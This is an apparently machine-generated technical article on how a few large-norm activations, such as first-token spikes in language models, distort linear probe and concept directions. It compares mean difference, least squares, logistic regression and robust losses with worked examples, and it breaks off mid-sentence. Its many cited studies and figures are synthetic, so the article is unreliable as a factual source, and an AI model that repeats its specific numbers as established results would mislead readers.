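# Robust and reweighted fitting of linear probes when a few inputs have very large norms

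## Linear probes, concept directions and inputs of unequal norm

A neural network represents each piece of its input as a list of numbers, which each layer revises. The pieces are tokens (words or parts of words) in a language model and small square patches of an image in a vision transformer. The list for one token or patch at one layer is called an activation. It is a vector with d coordinates, where d is often several thousand. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor trained on these activations, without changing the network, to predict some property of the input, such as whether a review is positive or a verb is in the past tense. The probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and, for classification, compares the sum with a threshold.

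Researchers often want a linear probe's weights as much as its predictions. The weight vector, scaled to unit length, gives a direction in activation space that many papers treat as the direction of the concept. This concept direction can be used to monitor a model or change its behavior. However, activations differ in norm (Euclidean length), sometimes by a factor of twenty within one sentence. An example's influence on the fit grows with its norm, so a few activations with very large norms can largely determine the direction of the weight vector.

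### Three estimators and what they are for

Take n training examples with activations x₁, …, xₙ and labels y of +1 (the concept is present) or −1 (it is absent). Logistic regression with a ridge penalty picks the weights w and offset b that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The margin of example i is yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b). It is positive when the probe classifies the example correctly, and the loss shrinks toward zero as the margin grows. The ridge penalty λ‖w‖² keeps the weights from growing without bound when some linear classifier labels all the training data correctly.

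Least squares fits the score to the label itself. With the activations stacked as the rows of a matrix X, and a ridge penalty again, the solution has a closed form:

$$w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) used this estimator, with one column of weights per class, to look for word identity and grammatical endings in 25 language models. *Norm or Direction?* (2026) uses it to fit image probes for 1,000 object classes, with targets of +1 and −1.

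The mean-difference direction needs no optimization. It is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones, usually scaled to unit length:

$$s=\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\lVert\mu_+-\mu_-\rVert}.$$

These estimators are closely related. If the classes are equal in size and the activations are centered, Xᵀy is the mean difference times n/2. Least squares therefore multiplies the mean difference by (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, up to scale, which shrinks it most along directions where the activations vary most. As λ grows, the shrinkage becomes more even across directions, and the least-squares direction approaches that of the mean difference.

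Detection uses the score w·x + b, with w and b usually fitted by logistic regression or least squares. Steering adds a multiple of a direction s to the activations while the model runs, so that x becomes x + αs. The standard choice of s is the mean difference, which Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, computed from 256 pairs of contrasting completions. A trained probe's weight vector can also serve as s, as in the experiments in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

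Success at detecting a concept is weak evidence of success at steering with it. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 17 concepts in three language models and measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Many concepts that a probe detected well barely responded to steering. Agarwal also found that replacing the mean difference with RepE, a related method that normalizes each contrasting pair, shifted AUROC by 0.15, while the choice of how to combine tokens shifted it by only 0.016. This comparison does not isolate the effect of normalization, but it suggests that the estimator deserves at least as much attention as the data it is fitted to.

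### Where very long activations come from

In language models, the main source of very large norms is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how they form. Early in the network, one or two feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) contain a trigger direction. When a token's input aligns with that direction, the block squares the overlap, multiplies it by a very large factor and adds the result to the same few coordinates every time. Later blocks add their outputs without erasing anything, so the spike persists until a block near the end adds its negative. In Llama 2 7B, block 4 of 64 creates the spike and block 62 cancels it. The spike can therefore affect a probe on a middle layer, but it is mostly gone from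 the final output.

The first token triggers this spike almost regardless of what it is. A token in these models can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so for the first token attention reduces to a fixed linear map, which brings nearly any token closer to triggering the spike. When Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item in first position, between 98.4% and 99.9% of items spiked, depending on the model. Full stops and newlines can spike too, because in early layers they also attend mostly to themselves. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single coordinate of the feed-forward block's input controls whether the spike appears in all six models they examined.

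For a probe, the relevant quantity is the norm of a token's whole vector relative to those of other tokens. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, measured this in LLaMA2-7B. At the second layer, the feed-forward block raises the first token's norm from about 3.5 to 932 on average, while ordinary tokens average about 47. The first full stop in a text also gets a high norm, whatever precedes it. These high-norm vectors all point in nearly the same direction, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between pairs of activations whose norms exceed 500.

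The size of the spike depends heavily on the model family. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 open models. The table gives a selection of their results, showing the largest and median absolute values of the coordinates in one extreme activation vector. The ratio is calculated from these two values.

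| Model | Largest coordinate | Median coordinate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.72 | 180 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,656 | 1.50 | 1,100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 570 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.00 | 2,600 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,800 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 |
| Gemma 3 27B (instruction-tuned) | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 |

A common criterion counts a coordinate as massive if it is greater than 100 and also more than a thousand times the median of its vector. Of the 24 models, 20 have at least one such coordinate. Larger models within a family usually have larger peaks, but peaks differ much more between families. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than comparable dense models, though only two pairs were compared.

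The cause of these large differences between families is not settled. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that an extra normalization step at the output of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, with no loss in language modeling performance. But Gemma models also normalize block outputs, and Gemma 3 has the largest peaks in the table, so this step can't fully explain the differences.

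Models also differ in how the spiking token's norm changes across layers. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the norm keeps rising after the layer where the spike begins in Llama 3.1 and Mistral but peaks sharply at that layer in Qwen3.

Vision transformers also produce a few activations with very large norms. In *SinkPruner*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that most patch activations in the image encoder of a multimodal model have norms below 60, while about 1% have norms between 60 and 250. In DINOv2, a self-supervised vision model, most norms are below 100 and 2.37% exceed 150. The patches with large norms tend to lie in uniform background, such as sky or walls. Wang and colleagues point out that norms in vision transformers grow gradually over the layers and that the affected patches are scattered across the image, so a researcher cannot exclude them by skipping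 a fixed position.

Whether a large-norm activation is useful also depends on the architecture. For Vision Mamba, an image model built without attention, *Norm or Direction?* fits the probe on only the 5, 10 or 20% of tokens with the largest norms and discards the rest as background.

### Long examples, large coordinates and wrong labels

Papers use "outlier" for at least three faults in a probe's training data, and fixing one may not fix the others. One is an unusual example, a single vector with a large norm, such as the vector for the first token of a text. Another is an unusual coordinate, whose values are large for every input. A third is a wrong label, which assigns an ordinary vector to the wrong class.

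Large coordinates can occur without a special token. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports massive activations in a small network trained on handwritten digits. Such a network holds one vector per image at each layer and has no token positions, so these activations can't be attributed to a first token or removed by dropping it.

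Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured how a dominant coordinate affects concept directions. At the positions that carry the text of a request, one coordinate held 59% of the variance in a Qwen model and 32% in a Llama model, against 1.4% in OLMo 3. In Qwen, the mean-difference directions for two separately defined concepts, "ethics" and "moral", had a cosine similarity of 0.90, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to the dominant coordinate. Reblitz-Richardson suggests standardizing each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both estimated from ordinary tokens at the same position. This raised the effective number of dimensions from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. However, the first two faults can't be distinguished by share of variance, because a coordinate has a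 large variance both when it swings widely on every input and when it varies little except for spikes on a few tokens.

Standardizing coordinates does not cap a long example. Suppose one example among 1,000 is 20 times as long as the rest, spread evenly over all coordinates. Its presence raises each coordinate's standard deviation by a factor of about 1.18, but that shrinks every example alike, so after standardizing it is still about 20 times as long as the others. If the excess sits in a single coordinate, the example can end up as far as √999, or about 32, standard deviations from the mean there, while the other 999 values shrink to almost nothing. (Leaving spiking tokens out of the sample that supplies the standard deviations avoids the squeeze, but then nothing limits the spike.)

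Dividing each activation by its own norm gives all examples the same length, but if they share the same huge coordinate, they still point in nearly the same direction. Neither this nor the previous operation can correct a wrong label.

| Remedy | What it does | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Shrinks any activation longer than a threshold to that threshold and keeps its direction | Long example |
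| Unit normalization | Divides every activation by its own norm | Long example |
| Trimming | Leaves out the examples with the largest norms or losses | Long example (by norm); wrong label (by loss) |
| Robust loss | Limits the pull of examples with large errors | Wrong label; a long example only if the probe fits it badly |
| Reweighting | Multiplies each example's loss by a chosen weight and leaves its activation alone | Whichever examples the weights single out |
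| Resampled ensemble | Fits several probes on random subsets or bootstrap samples (drawn with replacement) and combines them | A fault that only some of the samples contain |
| Coordinate standardization | Puts every coordinate on the same scale | Large coordinate |

### Which positions enter the training set

Whether large-norm inputs matter depends first on which tokens the researcher uses. A text of T tokens yields T activations, which the researcher can turn into training examples in several ways.

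Treating each token as its own example is the option most exposed to large-norm inputs. Each text's first token gets the text's label, but its activation holds no information about the rest of the text because the token can't attend to anything after it. If the model puts the same special start token before every input, the training set contains many copies of one vector with a very large norm, some labeled +1 and some −1, so some of them are in effect mislabeled.

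Mean pooling averages the activations of a text into one vector. For a linear probe, scoring the average is the same as averaging the token scores, so the two versions in use differ only in how researchers train them. Pooling dilutes the first token without removing it. If c is the start token's activation, it contributes c/T to the average, which means that short texts get more of it. The mean difference between two classes then contains the term

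$$c\left(\overline{1/T}_{+}-\overline{1/T}_{-}\right),$$

where the bars denote averages over the positive and the negative texts. It vanishes if the two classes have the same mix of lengths. With the LLaMA2-7B norm of 932, positive texts of 20 tokens and negative texts of 40, its length is about 23, half the norm of an ordinary activation, and it has nothing to do with the concept. With texts of 300 and 500 tokens it would be about 1.2. Agarwal's passages mostly fall in that longer range, which may be one reason why mean pooling did well there.

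Careful studies exclude the tokens with very large norms. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) averages activations over the prompt, leaving out the start token and tokens that consist only of whitespace. During that project, merely changing how a file encoded its line breaks altered the tokens and reversed the sign of a main result.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each coordinate over the text, is more sensitive to outliers than averaging. It still gave the best results on two of the paper's three tasks.

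Reading only the last token of the prompt often avoids the problem. Reblitz-Richardson checked the control token that ends a chat prompt, just before the model's answer. In Llama, the coordinate that held 32% of the variance elsewhere did not dominate at this position, and standardizing changed little. In OLMo, the largest coordinate held 0.2% of the variance. This evidence comes from one research program and a few models. One drawback of this position is that its activations vary along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions, far fewer than at the positions that carry the request.

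The last token position does not guarantee equal norms either. Aparin and Gaintseva compared last-token norms across prompts and found them fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but much more variable in Gemma.

A prompt that ends in a full stop or newline could make the spike reappear. How often delimiters spike is somewhat disputed. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), boundary tokens have a median magnitude of 0.71 in the massive-activation coordinates, against 0.73 for content tokens, and there is no sign of a separate high group. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that only the first full stop of a text is affected in LLaMA2-7B. So few cases would hardly show in the distribution over all boundary tokens.

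Position probably also explains why Li and Subramani report maximum activations of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, although Sun and colleagues found spikes for 99.8% of first tokens in that model. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Li and Subramani report a maximum of about 8,000, in line with the table above. They recorded only the words they were probing. Llama's tokenizer puts a start token before the text, and the spike occurs on that token. Qwen's tokenizer doesn't add one, so the spike occurs on the first real word. A probing dataset with no high-norm examples for one model can therefore contain them for another.

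Applying a direction at different token positions from the one used in training can also reduce performance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language* (2026) found that directions fitted at the last token did worse in every case when they were used to score each token and the maximum was kept, even with special tokens excluded. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) found that the choice of token also had a large effect on steering performance across 512 concepts, with a similar pattern for logistic regression, linear regression and mean differences.

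### Three yardsticks

A remedy can help in one respect and do nothing in another, so judging it takes more than one measure. Held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on new examples from the same source as the training data, is the easiest to measure but the least informative about direction. Many papers report AUROC instead. Agarwal's training sets have 1,400 passages per concept, and an activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates. With more coordinates than examples, many different weight vectors can generally classify the training data without error. Two of them can agree on most new examples and still point in clearly different directions.

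Directional stability measures that disagreement. Fit the probe on K different samples of the same data, scale the weight vectors to unit length, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}w_i\cdot w_j .$$

A value near 1 means that the direction hardly depends on which examples were sampled, but the direction can still be wrong. If the same spike or oversized coordinate dominates every sample, the fits will agree for that reason alone, as Qwen's "ethics" and "moral" directions did.

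Transfer is the probe's performance on data from a source it was not fit on, such as another dataset, topic or style of prompt. It is the hardest of the three to satisfy by accident, because a direction that depends on text length or punctuation in one dataset will usually fail on data where those patterns differ. For a direction meant for steering, the corresponding test is whether adding it changes the model's behavior as intended on new prompts.

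## How far one large example can turn a fitted probe

The effect of a single activation on a probe depends on the activation's norm, how well the probe classifies it, and the strength of the ridge penalty. Depending on the penalty, an example with 100 times the norm of the rest can turn the weight vector by 45 degrees or have almost no effect.

### The pull of one example

At the minimum of the ridge-penalized logistic loss, the gradient with respect to w is zero. Without the offset b, rearranging that condition gives

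$$w=\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(-m_i)\,y_i x_i,\qquad m_i=y_i\,w\cdot x_i,$$

where σ(t) = 1/(1+e⁻ᵗ) is the sigmoid function and mᵢ is the margin. Each activation enters the weight vector with a factor σ(−mᵢ). This factor is close to 1 for a badly misclassified example, ½ for one on the decision boundary and close to 0 for one that the probe classifies correctly by a wide margin. The length of the example's gradient is σ(−mᵢ)‖xᵢ‖, so a large norm matters little once the margin is large.

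Removing example i takes away its own term and also shifts the margins of the other examples, which changes their terms. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the penalized loss over the remaining examples, accounts for this second effect:

$$w-w_{(-i)}\approx\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\sigma(-m_i)\,y_i x_i,\qquad H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(m_j)\sigma(-m_j)\,x_jx_j^\top+2\lambda I .$$

This is the example's influence on the weights, a formula from classical robust statistics. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) uses a version whose error stays much smaller than the influence itself when dimensions and examples grow together. H is large in directions where many examples near the boundary vary, and falls to 2λ in directions where the other examples have no component. Its inverse therefore amplifies an example with a large component in a direction that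 the others lack, as a massive activation often has.

For least squares, with the ridge penalty as before, the corresponding formula is exact:

$$w-w_{(-i)}=(X_{-i}^\top X_{-i}+\lambda I)^{-1}(y_i-w\cdot x_i)\,x_i .$$

In least squares, an example's pull is its residual times its activation. Because the labels are +1 and −1, the residual has size |1 − mᵢ|, where mᵢ is the margin, and it grows as the margin moves away from 1 in either direction. Least squares therefore penalizes a margin of 50 as heavily as a margin of −48. For the mean difference, removing a positive example changes the result by the distance between that example and the mean of the other positives, divided by the number of positives. This change doesn't depend on how well any probe classifies the example.

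The table shows the factor that multiplies the example's length in each case. For the mean difference, that length is the distance from the class mean.

| Margin | Mean difference | Least squares | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 6 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 1 | 49 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

### Strong and weak ridge penalties

A very strong ridge penalty keeps the weights near zero. All margins are then near zero too, and every factor σ(−mᵢ) is close to ½. With balanced classes,

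$$w\approx\frac{1}{4\lambda n}\sum_i y_ix_i=\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{8\lambda},$$

so the logistic probe points in the mean-difference direction and long examples dominate it. (With a fitted offset, this also holds for classes of unequal size.)

Stopping training early has a similar effect. After one step of size η from zero weights, gradient descent on balanced classes reaches η(μ₊ − μ₋)/4, which again points in the mean-difference direction. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compared the path of gradient descent with the path of ridge solutions as the penalty weakens in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. Matched points on the two paths differ in direction by at most 45 degrees, and in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. A 45-degree bound is loose for anyone who wants to interpret the weights.

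How strong the penalty must be depends on the longest example. Its own term adds ‖xᵢ‖²/(4λn) to its margin, so λ has to grow with the square of the largest norm before that margin is negligible. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, found the same scaling for the soft-margin support vector machine. This related classifier penalizes only margins below 1, and a parameter C sets the cost of those violations, so a small C corresponds to a strong ridge penalty. With balanced classes, its direction is exactly the mean difference whenever

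$$C<\frac{2}{\max(n_+,n_-)\,D^2},$$

where D is the largest distance between a positive and a negative example. One example that makes D 20 times as large lowers this threshold by a factor of 400. When the classes are unequal, a small C forces every member of the smaller class into the solution with equal weight, including any outlier. Carmichael and Marron suggest that this can explain why performance sometimes drops suddenly as C shrinks.

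When the data are separable and the penalty is weak, the opposite happens. The weights and margins grow, and σ(−mᵢ) approaches e^(−mᵢ). An example whose margin exceeds the smallest one by 10 then has a factor about 22,000 times smaller than the example with the smallest margin. As the penalty vanishes, the probe's direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, which has the largest possible minimum margin (*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, 2025). *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that gradient descent without any penalty reaches the same direction, though very slowly. Reweighting the examples by fixed amounts doesn't change the limit (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, 2022).

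Only the examples closest to the boundary determine the maximum-margin direction. They are often short, because for a given angle to the weight vector the margin is proportional to the norm. Suppose that all training activations are perpendicular to one another, as unrelated vectors in many dimensions roughly are. Without an offset, the maximum-margin weights are then

$$w=\sum_i \frac{y_i x_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert^2}.$$

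Each term has length 1/‖xᵢ‖, so an example with 20 times the norm of the others contributes a twentieth as much. Real activations share common directions, and an example with a large norm can still end up near the boundary, but a large norm does not by itself give an example more influence in this regime.

However, weakening the penalty to reduce the influence of long examples can greatly increase the number of examples a probe needs. Wu and colleagues studied Gaussian inputs with noisy labels and more effective dimensions than examples. For a broad class of such problems, gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time needs only polynomially many examples to get close to the best achievable error rate. Any classifier that fits all the training labels, including the maximum-margin classifier, needs exponentially many.

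### A hundred points in the plane

An example dataset has 50 negative examples at (−1, 0), 49 positive ones at (1, 0) and one positive example at (1, 100). The first coordinate encodes the concept, and the last example differs from the other positives only in the second coordinate. A probe without an offset should point along the first axis.

The positives have mean (1, 2) and the negatives have mean (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 2), which lies 45 degrees from the first axis. One example in a hundred has given an irrelevant coordinate the same weight as the concept. Shortening that example to length 1 would reduce the turn to 0.6 degrees. A logistic probe with a very strong ridge penalty also turns by 45 degrees. The maximum-margin direction doesn't turn at all, because all 100 examples have a margin of at least 1 along the first axis, and any tilt would lower the margin of every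 example except the large one.

Ordinary least squares also gives exactly the first axis here, but only because the long example's first coordinate is 1, so a weight vector of (1, 0) gives it a score equal to its target. Moving the example to (50, 50) changes the solution to (1, −0.98), about 44 degrees from the first axis. The other 99 examples still require a first weight of 1, which alone would give the long example a score of 50 when its target is 1, so the second weight has to cancel the excess. The first axis would still put the long example on the correct side, but least squares turns the probe until it is almost perpendicular to the example, which lowers the score to 1. The long example's residual is then zero, so a search for large residuals after fitting would miss it.

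The mean difference moves in the other direction, toward the long example. It becomes (2.98, 1), a turn of about 18.5 degrees.

The next table adds logistic probes with intermediate penalties, found by setting the gradient to zero. Positive angles are turns toward the long example and negative angles are turns away from it.

| Estimator | Last example at (1, 100) | Last example at (50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
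| Mean difference | 45° | 18.5° |
| Logistic, λ = 100 | 42° | 17° |
| Logistic, λ = 10 | 25° | 8° |
| Logistic, λ = 1 | 7° | 0° |
| Logistic, λ = 0.01 | 0.9° | 0° |
| Maximum margin | 0° | 0° |
| Least squares, no penalty | 0° | −44° |

A penalty of λ = 1 is already strong for the 99 ordinary examples, whose margins are only about 0.2. But the example at (1, 100) has a margin near 2.9, so it has little influence on the fit. For a range of penalties, the logistic probe therefore behaves roughly like a mean difference computed without that example.

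As the penalty increases, the least-squares direction rotates through the correct one. In the (50, 50) case, it starts at −44 degrees, crosses zero near λ = 4,850 (on the scale of XᵀX, not averaged over examples) and ends at 18.5 degrees, the angle of the mean difference. A researcher who picks the penalty by validation accuracy could get any angle between these endpoints.

Early stopping is less predictable because its effect depends on the step size. With the last example at (1, 100) and a step size of 1, the first step reaches (0.5, 0.5). The long example then has a margin of 50.5 and contributes almost no gradient, so the second weight stays at about 0.5 while the first grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Reducing the angle to 5 degrees takes about 300 steps, and reducing it to 1 degree takes nearly three trillion. A step size of 0.01 avoids overshooting in the second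 weight, and the angle falls to about 6 degrees after 100 steps.

### Good and bad leverage points

In robust statistics, a leverage point is an example whose inputs lie far from the rest, whatever its label. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) calls a leverage point good if the regression fits it well, because it then makes the fit more accurate, and bad if its residual is large. A vertical outlier has ordinary inputs but a large residual. The paper identifies one good leverage point, three bad ones and one vertical outlier in a classic dataset of 21 measurements from a chemical plant.

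A large-norm example is a good leverage point for a probe if it is correctly labeled and a bad one if it falls on the wrong side of the boundary. The example at (50, 50) is therefore good for logistic regression, but it acts as a bad leverage point in least squares because its score is far from its target.

Basu, Ghosh and colleagues (2016), in *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models*, summarize theory showing that, in logistic regression without a penalty, good leverage points and vertical outliers have bounded influence, while a bad leverage point's influence grows without limit as its norm increases. They illustrate this with two standard normal inputs, true weights of 1 on both, and one added example from the negative class. The added example's influence vanishes as it moves far to the negative side and becomes very large as it moves far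 to the positive side.

The factor σ(−m), where m is the margin, explains why the pull of a large example depends on whether it is classified correctly. As a correctly classified example gets longer with the weights held fixed, its norm and margin grow in proportion, but the factor shrinks exponentially. The pull therefore peaks at a margin of about 1.28 and then falls toward zero. For a misclassified example, the factor approaches 1, so the pull keeps growing with the norm.

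Long examples that lie along the boundary fall between the two cases. In the setting of Basu and colleagues, an example at (t, −t) has a score of zero however large t is, and its pull is half its norm. The example at (1, 100) is close to this case when the probe starts along the first axis, and a massive activation unrelated to the concept would be too. Such an example becomes harmless only after the probe has tilted enough to give it a comfortable margin, though a small tilt can be enough if the example is very long.

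A long example directly on the wrong side is much worse. Suppose a positive example at (−100, 0) replaces the last of the hundred points. The mean difference reverses, because the first coordinates of the other 99 points, multiplied by their labels, add up to 99, and the new example contributes −100. Logistic regression also reverses, whatever the ridge penalty, because at zero weights its loss decreases as the first weight becomes negative. Without a penalty, the first weight is about −0.0002, and the probe misclassifies 99 of the 100 examples.

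One large example can turn a fitted probe sharply even when the data are linearly separable. If the example is at (−100, 1), the maximum-margin direction has to turn by 89.4 degrees to classify every example correctly.

### When dimensions rival examples

Language-model probes often have about as many dimensions as examples, or more. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, fitted ridge-penalized logistic probes to six models and six datasets, and report that labeled activations are often nearly separable. They chose λ by validation accuracy for each model, layer and concept, so probes in one study can fall into different regularization regimes. Tuning also improved directional stability, whose median was 0.90 for tuned penalties and 0.81 for a fixed weak one when they repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the data. The difference-of-means direction was even more stable on average across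 layers, but its accuracy was 7.15 percentage points lower than that of the tuned probes.

Their theory assumes Gaussian inputs, which in many dimensions all have nearly the same norm. In *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions*, Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2023) instead drew a separate variance for each example, so that some lie much farther from their class center than others, and derived the test error in the limit of many dimensions and examples. Earlier work had found that for two balanced Gaussian classes, the best ridge penalty is infinite, which amounts to using the mean difference. With heavy-tailed norms and squared loss, Adomaityte et al. found that the best penalty is finite and depends on the ratio of examples to dimensions, so the mean difference is no longer optimal.

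Examples with large norms don't always make the task harder. At equal covariance, the heavy-tailed classes had lower test error than Gaussian ones, because most examples lie closer to their class center when a few account for much of the variance. Heavy-tailed data also stay separable with more examples per dimension, which extends the range where the maximum-margin limit applies. These results concern error on new data with the same heavy tails, not how far the probe's direction turns.

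Cui analyzes the influence of individual examples. When examples far outnumber dimensions, an example's influence depends only on the example itself and the underlying distribution. When the two numbers are comparable, it also depends on the rest of the training set. Cui derived the distribution of influence across a training set in this second case and checked it on simulated logistic regression with two examples per dimension. Most examples have low or moderate influence, and average influence falls with distance from the decision boundary. At a given distance, misclassified examples have much more influence than correctly classified ones. Cui found a related pattern when adding artificial examples to image features from handwritten digits and chest X-rays and measuring the change in test error.

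But Cui's theory also assumes Gaussian inputs. In the simulations with 3,000 dimensions, norms vary by only about 1%, so the differences in influence come almost entirely from the margin. To see what a large norm would add, one can use an equation from the same derivation. If m⁰ is the example's margin under a probe fitted without it, its margin after joining the training set solves

$$m=m^0+\gamma\,\sigma(-m),\qquad \gamma=\tfrac{1}{n}\,x^\top H^{-1}x .$$

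γ measures how easily the example raises its own margin, and it grows with the square of the example's norm. For an example of ordinary length, γ is small when examples far outnumber dimensions and can be around 1 when the two numbers are comparable. Each entry in the table is the example's influence when it is 20 times as long, divided by its influence at ordinary length, with its direction and H held fixed.

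| Margin at ordinary length, under the probe fitted without it | Few dimensions (γ = 0.01) | Many dimensions (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong side) | 27 | 1.9 |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 10 | 0.6 |
| 1 (correct side) | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With many dimensions, the probe can usually fit a high-norm example by changing its weights slightly in a direction that hardly affects the other examples. Even an example on the wrong side gains less than a factor of two. This calculation suggests that a single high-norm example may distort a lightly penalized logistic probe on real activations less than the two-dimensional cases imply, but the same reasoning does not apply to the mean difference.

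However, high-norm activations rarely occur alone. Removing one first-token vector leaves its near-copies in the data, so the probe's direction may change little even if the group as a whole determines it. Cui leaves the influence of groups in many dimensions as an open problem.

Suppose the training set contains 100 copies of a start-token vector with the LLaMA2-7B norm of 932, 60 labeled positive and 40 labeled negative. If the probe has no offset, the logistic loss on these copies is lowest at a score of log(60/40), or about 0.41. The probe can produce that score with a weight of only 0.0004 along the vector. If each class has 1,000 examples in total, the same imbalance adds a component of length 19 to the difference between the class means, about two-fifths of the norm of an ordinary activation.

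## Theory of robust losses, norm clipping and trimming

An example's contribution to a linear probe's gradient is the slope of the loss at that example multiplied by its activation. A robust loss limits the slope, norm clipping limits the activation's norm, and trimming removes the example. If an example is influential because of its norm, limiting the slope often leaves most of that influence in place.

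### Why capping the residual is not enough

Huber's loss is the best-known robust loss for regression. For a residual r, the label minus the probe's score, it is quadratic up to a threshold k and linear beyond it:

$$\ell(r)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 r^2 & |r|\le k\\ k|r|-\tfrac12k^2 & |r|>k.\end{cases}$$

The slope of the Huber loss never exceeds k, whereas the slope of the squared loss grows with the residual. But the fitted weights solve Σ ℓ′(rᵢ)xᵢ = 0, and an extreme xᵢ can still make its term arbitrarily large, as Loh (2015) points out in *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators*. The loss in *Robust Mixture Regressions and EM Algorithms via the Log-Truncated Likelihood* (2026), whose slope grows only with the logarithm of the residual, also puts no upper limit on an example's influence as its norm grows.

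Huber's loss has the same minimum as least squares in the hundred-point example with its last point at (50, 50). That solution, (1, −0.98), fits all 100 examples exactly, so every residual is zero and the cap never applies. It is 44 degrees away from the correct axis.

Logistic regression gains even less from a cap, because the slope of the logistic loss already lies between 0 and 1. *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012) calls the logistic loss robust for this reason, but notes that logistic regression has no bounded influence function. Its theory assumes bounded inputs.

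Yu, Aslan and Schuurmans proved in *A Polynomial-time Form of Robust Regression* that, when a regression is fitted with any non-constant convex loss, a single example can change the fit by an unbounded amount if inputs can have arbitrarily large norms. This remains true with a ridge penalty.

The length of a classifier's weight vector is a poor measure of how much outliers have damaged the fit, because the weights can stay small while their direction is badly wrong. Dong and Guo (2020), in *Breakdown point of penalized logistic regression*, proved that penalized logistic weights stay bounded for any data. Outliers tend to shrink the weights toward zero, as Chi and Scott (2018) illustrate in *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*.

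Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018), in *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point*, therefore measure the smallest fraction of examples that an adversary must replace to turn the weight vector by at least 90 degrees. They prove that replacing one example is enough for logistic regression, the support vector machine and least squares. In their illustration, two classes of 100 examples have means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and they move one positive example to about (−240, 0). This raises the logistic probe's error rate to 45% and makes its weights point away from the true direction. The outlier affects the fit more than the other 199 examples combined, as the one at (−100, 0) did in the hundred-point example.

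### Losses whose pull fades

A bounded loss can do better on badly misclassified examples because its slope must eventually fall to zero. Let p = σ(m) be the probability that the probe assigns to an example's given label, where m is the margin. The ordinary logistic loss is −log p. Bianco and Yohai proposed in 1996 to pass it through a bounded, increasing function ρ and add a correction:

$$\phi(m)=\rho(-\log p)+G(p)+G(1-p),\qquad G(t)=\int_0^t\rho'(-\log u)\,du .$$

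The correction ensures that the estimator recovers the true weights from enough clean data. Bianco, Boente and Chebi (2019), in *Penalized robust estimators in logistic regression with applications to sparse models*, give the resulting slope. In terms of p, an example's pull is its activation times

$$(1-p)\,\nu,\qquad \nu=\rho'(-\log p)\,(1-p)+\rho'(-\log(1-p))\,p .$$

The factor 1 − p is the same as in ordinary logistic regression, and ν is an extra weight that depends on how extreme the score is.

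Some choices of ρ leave the problem without a solution, according to *Unified Robust Estimation* (2020). Croux and Haesbroeck fixed this in 2003 with a function whose derivative is

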